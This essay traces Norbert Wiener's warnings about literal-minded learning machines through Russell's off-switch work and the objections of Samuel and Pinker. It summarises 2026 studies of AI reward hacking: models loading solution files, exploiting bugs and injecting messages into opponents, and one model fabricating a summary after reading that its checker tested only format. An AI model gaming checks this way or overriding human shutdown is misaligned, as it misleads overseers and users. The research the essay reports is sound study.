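The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the human's decisions have to be before the robot should defer to her. Sometimes this is desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. But a robot that is confident and mistaken would also have a reason to override an adult who sometimes errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

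The game addresses part of Wiener's argument. A robot that announces its plan and waits has given up its speed and has not yet done anything irrevocable. But the human in the game knows what the action is worth to her, and Wiener doubted that people would know this about a machine's plans in time. The owner of the bottle factory could answer well if the machine asked each morning whether to make another 10,000 bottles. A general shown a strategy that a machine computed in an hour and a person would need years to understand might do little better than guess.

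Learning what people want is also difficult, as Russell explains in *If We Succeed*. A machine that watches someone lose at chess, and assumes that people always act rationally, might conclude that the player wanted to lose. People's preferences also change, so it is unclear whether a machine should serve the preferences a person has in 2022 or those the same person has in 2035. The machine might also gradually shift those preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Wiener saw part of this problem when he wrote in *God and Golem* that people must in time reconsider what their systems optimize, because the circumstances of one period are a poor guide for the next.

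Russell now has doubts about the word "alignment". In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same interview, says that he regrets introducing the term in 2014. People take it to mean that they must build a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable.

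He wants governments to certify AI models before release, as they certify airliners. In *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), an interview in the German business newspaper Handelsblatt, he demands that companies prove their systems safe and useful to people. He concedes there that safety is fairly easy to define for an aircraft but hard for AI.

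## Where the readings part, and what the sceptics say

Bynum and Russell both assume that Wiener had found a real danger. Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program was Wiener's main example of a learning machine, disagreed. He published a refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". It has no will, he argued, and unless it malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people did not put in. He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines.

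This is a fair description of his own program, since it only applied his rules to the record of its games. Bynum could also welcome part of the argument, because if a machine has no intentions of its own, the blame for what it does must fall on a person.

### What people put in

Wiener had attacked Samuel's premise before Samuel stated it. His article opens with the belief, which he attributes to "the man in the street", that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He says people often conclude from this that they can always interfere with the machine and change its policy. But this conclusion does not follow. Someone who asks a computer for the millionth digit of pi has supplied everything that determines the answer and still does not know it. In *God and Golem*, Wiener accepts that "in one sense" designers build in all of a learning machine's unexpected intelligence, and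 denies only that they must have foreseen every habit it acquires.

The gap grows as machines learn at more levels. In the 1960 article, Wiener points out that a chess player chooses moves, the strategy behind them, the considerations that favour that strategy, and how much of the past is still a useful guide. Engineers had built very successful machines with a fixed policy and were beginning to build ones that improve their policy. Wiener saw no definite limit to how many levels they could add. He concluded that this kind of programming leaves the designer without "an effective understanding" of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

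Samuel therefore concedes more with the phrase "subsidiary intentions" than he seems to have noticed. The bottle factory's ruinous surplus follows from its owner's instruction to maximize production, so it is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense. Wiener's argument requires only that a machine carry out instructions, whether or not it has a will. Samuel's reply works better against some of Wiener's comparisons, such as the one to a clever slave who comes to dominate his master, because a slave has wishes of his own.

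Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called artificial intelligence "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a calmer paper from 1952, in which Wiener had said that the dangers of machines came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from an independent will. Samuel called that paper level-headed and Wiener's later concern with automation "almost paranoid". By 1981 computers had done a great deal of good, and the automatic factory, which Wiener had expected within twenty years, had still not fully arrived.

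That is a fair criticism of Wiener's timetable. But Samuel also says that Wiener was calm in 1952 partly because he believed computers would always be too bulky to do what a brain does. Samuel then reports that engineers would soon fit a million circuit elements on a one-centimetre-square chip. If Wiener's calm depended on a limit that engineers were removing, their success was a reason to worry more.

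The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a newer version of the objection in the anthology *Possible Minds*. He argues that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation, since an intelligent machine need not want power. He also doubts that a machine intelligent enough to cause a catastrophe would misunderstand what people had asked for. The first argument, like Samuel's, does not apply to the bottle factory, because that example does not depend on a machine having motives. Experiments can provide some evidence about the second.

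### The machine or its users

Some of the best support for Samuel comes from Wiener himself. In December 1948 Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. It would collect data on production and markets, combine them with average human psychology, and predict how a situation would probably develop. The state would become the best-informed player in every human game, and could offer the other players a choice between immediate ruin and planned cooperation. Dubarle doubted that such a machine was close, because the rules of human affairs change as people react to events, and he cited the Gallup Poll's experience in that year's American election. But he thought people could become predictable enough if a skilled player exploited the ignorance of the masses, or if people willingly left their decisions to a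 few.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener quotes the review at length and says the machine is "far too crude" to take control by itself. He fears that a group of people might use such machines to control everyone else, or that leaders might govern by methods as indifferent to human possibilities as if they had been conceived mechanically. He thought a version of the governing machine was already operating on both sides of the Cold War, made up of people who set policy by a mechanical technique, with no single computer in charge. This is why he ends the chapter with bureaus and corporations, writing that a "Monkey's Paw of skin and bone" is quite as deadly as one made of steel.

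Bynum's emphasis on human responsibility fits these pages well, and Wiener wrote in the same spirit earlier and later. Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017) quotes his letter in the January 1947 *Atlantic Monthly*, where he wrote that the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had put unlimited powers in the hands of the people they were least inclined to trust. He then refused to work on weapons and turned down grants from the Department of Defense.

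In *God and Golem*, Wiener describes the "gadget worshiper", who admires machines partly because they let him avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision. Wiener compares this to putting some blank cartridges among the live ones for a firing squad, and he expects the official who pushes the button in an atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way. Machines also appeal to such people because they never object, while a human subordinate might give a questioning glance.

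The 1960 article is Russell's best support. Wiener writes there that "the dominance of the machine" that Samuel Butler foresaw "comes nearer and nearer" as machines become more efficient and work at a higher level. Six years earlier, he had told readers not to take Butler's foresight too seriously, and had used Butler to stress that the danger lay in "what man makes of" the machine.

Wiener still feared the machines' users after he came to fear the machines themselves. His reassurance in 1954 was conditional, since he wrote that the machine's weakness had saved people "so far". By 1960 a program had learned to beat its author, so he could revise his estimate of the machines without giving up his view of their users. The 1964 book includes both the gadget worshiper and the learning machine that follows its instructions literally, and each makes the other more dangerous. A person who wants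 to avoid responsibility is unlikely to think hard about the goal he gives a machine or to check how the machine pursues it.

### Whether learning machines take goals literally

Wiener had only stories to support his claim that learning machines would be literal-minded, and one of his own examples seems to contradict it. He says that a chess machine that learns without the rules as constraints may take up a different task, but it is unclear how it could do that and still pursue its stated goal to the letter.

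It can do so if it keeps its criterion of merit and drops everything else. Suppose a program scores a point whenever the opposing king leaves the board. If nothing in the program rules out illegal moves, it may learn to delete the king. A spectator would say it had stopped playing chess, but it would still be winning by its criterion. AI researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking: satisfying the literal terms of a goal in a way that the people who set it did not want.

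Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, built a set of games to measure cheating by AI models. In 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues had studied an AI agent playing chess with access to the game's whole codebase, but they relied on a language model to judge what the agent did. Roth and colleagues built the opportunities to cheat into their games, so an ordinary program could detect each use. They tested 12 models on 21 games. Depending on the game, a model could open a file containing the solution, exploit a bug in the rules, read its opponent's instructions or write messages into its opponent's input.

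Roth and colleagues' version of the Tower of Hanoi closely matches Wiener's chess machine. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Roth and colleagues told the models to follow the rules but loosened the check, so the program accepted the forbidden move and the rule was, in Wiener's terms, no longer a constraint. With *n* disks, a legal solution takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A player who ignores the rule can pile all the smaller disks on the spare peg, move the largest, and then put the others back on top of it, which takes only 2*n* − 1 moves.

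| Disks | Fewest legal moves | Moves if the player ignores the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 31 | 9 |
| 7 | 127 | 13 |

Roth and colleagues found that most models cheated more as the games got harder. One reason may be that the shortcut saves 2 moves with three disks but 114 with seven.

Averaged over the four kinds of opportunity, the models cheated in 17.2% of runs of three games. The rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The models cheated most often when the opportunity was a bug, at 34.8%. Some of these cases may be innocent, because the instructions did not forbid opening other files and a model might open one out of curiosity. But in some of the written reasoning that Roth and colleagues collected, models acknowledge the rules, dismiss the legitimate options and then cheat. This is evidence against Pinker's second argument, because these models had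 understood what people wanted and did something else.

Another experiment comes closer to testing whether learning itself is to blame. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The second model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. A relative increase of 50%, for example, would raise a rate from 10% to 15%.

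In one of the eight settings, a data-entry job, a task file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program that would check its work, saw that it tested only the answers' format, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. In another setting, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale.

The comparison supports Wiener, but part of the increase in cheating may reflect greater ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the models without the extra training sometimes got stuck in the more complicated settings before they had a chance to cheat. The researchers also had no access to the training of the leading companies' models, so they cannot tell how much of the cheating came from tricks that training had rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning.

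Wiener's wording was too strong. He wrote that a machine set to play for victory "will not pay the slightest attention" to anything else, but the models in these tests usually did pay attention. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rate of cheating ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which sometimes tried to change the constraints of its task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on twenty programming tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a separate baseline, and concluded that recent Claude models no longer cheat the way users had reported earlier ones did.

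Twenty tasks are a narrow basis for that conclusion, and they also show how hard it is to count cheating. In one task, every model searched the system's software in a way that looked suspicious, but the task was to repair a build system, and a good engineer would have searched there too. Testers have to decide what whoever wrote a task wanted before they can say that a machine has ignored it.

The degree of literal-mindedness therefore varies between models, and training can increase it. These tests involve puzzles, where cheating harms nobody, and they do not cover the rest of Wiener's 1960 argument, about speed and irreversible results.

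### Rules, responsibility or doubt

Bynum suggested that machines that make decisions need something like a code of ethics, and researchers have tried very short ones. When Roth and colleagues explicitly forbade hacking, all five models they tested cheated less but did not stop. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models exactly which trick to avoid. Gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell much less in programming tasks where one of the tests was wrong. They point out that developers would not know every trick in advance, so their prohibitions would be less precise and probably work less well. Wiener saw the same limit in failsafe devices, which also depend on knowing the danger in advance.

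In these experiments, a written rule acts as a preference in Wiener's sense. Restoring the check on disk sizes would turn the rule into a constraint and end that trick, but no check that simple can establish whether an assistant has treated a customer fairly.

Wiener also distrusted permanent codes. In a 1961 article for the Soviet journal *Voprosy Filosofii*, he argued that every generation or so, people must reassess what science contributes to a stable society. The journal published a much longer article alongside his, criticizing it from a strictly Marxist standpoint. He expected Americans would have objected almost as strongly from their own prejudices. In *God and Golem*, Wiener says that "rigidity itself" is deadly, whatever form it takes. By this argument, people would have to keep revising a machine's code of ethics, and someone would have to answer for the revisions.

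Bynum is right to insist on that responsibility, but it does not stop a machine from going wrong. A manager whose sales assistant logs an invalid sale is still responsible for it, and may first hear of it from the customer. Responsibility helps mainly beforehand, by giving people a reason to test the machine and watch what it does.

Russell proposes a machine that is unsure what people want. Ideally, it would ask what to do if it found an empty task file. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried something slightly similar by telling models that they could skip a task they could not do, or stop work. In the data-entry job, gaming fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. It fell less in the programming tasks, and across all three settings only the OpenAI and xAI models improved clearly. This does not test Russell's design, because the researchers changed the models' instructions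 and not their objectives. But it suggests that machines sometimes cheat because their instructions give them no acceptable way to fail, and that adding a single sentence to those instructions can partly correct the problem.

### Influence or resemblance

Russell has certainly read Wiener, since he quotes the 1960 article and took the title of a chapter from it. This does not show that Wiener led him to the problem, and Russell's remedy differs from Wiener's. The link to experimental research is weaker still. Neither Roth and colleagues nor Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues list Wiener among their references. Both cite a 2020 article on specification gaming by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, and Roth and colleagues also cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016).

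An idea can spread without its author's name, so missing citations do not rule out influence. But a claim of influence needs positive evidence, such as a letter, a course or an acknowledgement. People who already knew the modern arguments later read the 1960 article and noticed how much it overlapped with them, but that overlap is not enough to show influence.

The same caution applies to Wiener's legacy outside AI. Technology and Society connects him with the Union of Concerned Scientists, which two physicists from his university founded in 1969, and with the field of science and technology studies. Wiener's influence on both is plausible, but the evidence given is mostly that they shared his aims.

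Samuel's refutation is better evidence that the 1960 article reached AI researchers at the time, because it shows that a pioneer of machine learning read Wiener's warning within four months and rejected it. But Russell still called the article "little-known" in 2019, so Wiener looks more like a forerunner whom alignment researchers rediscovered than the founder of their field.
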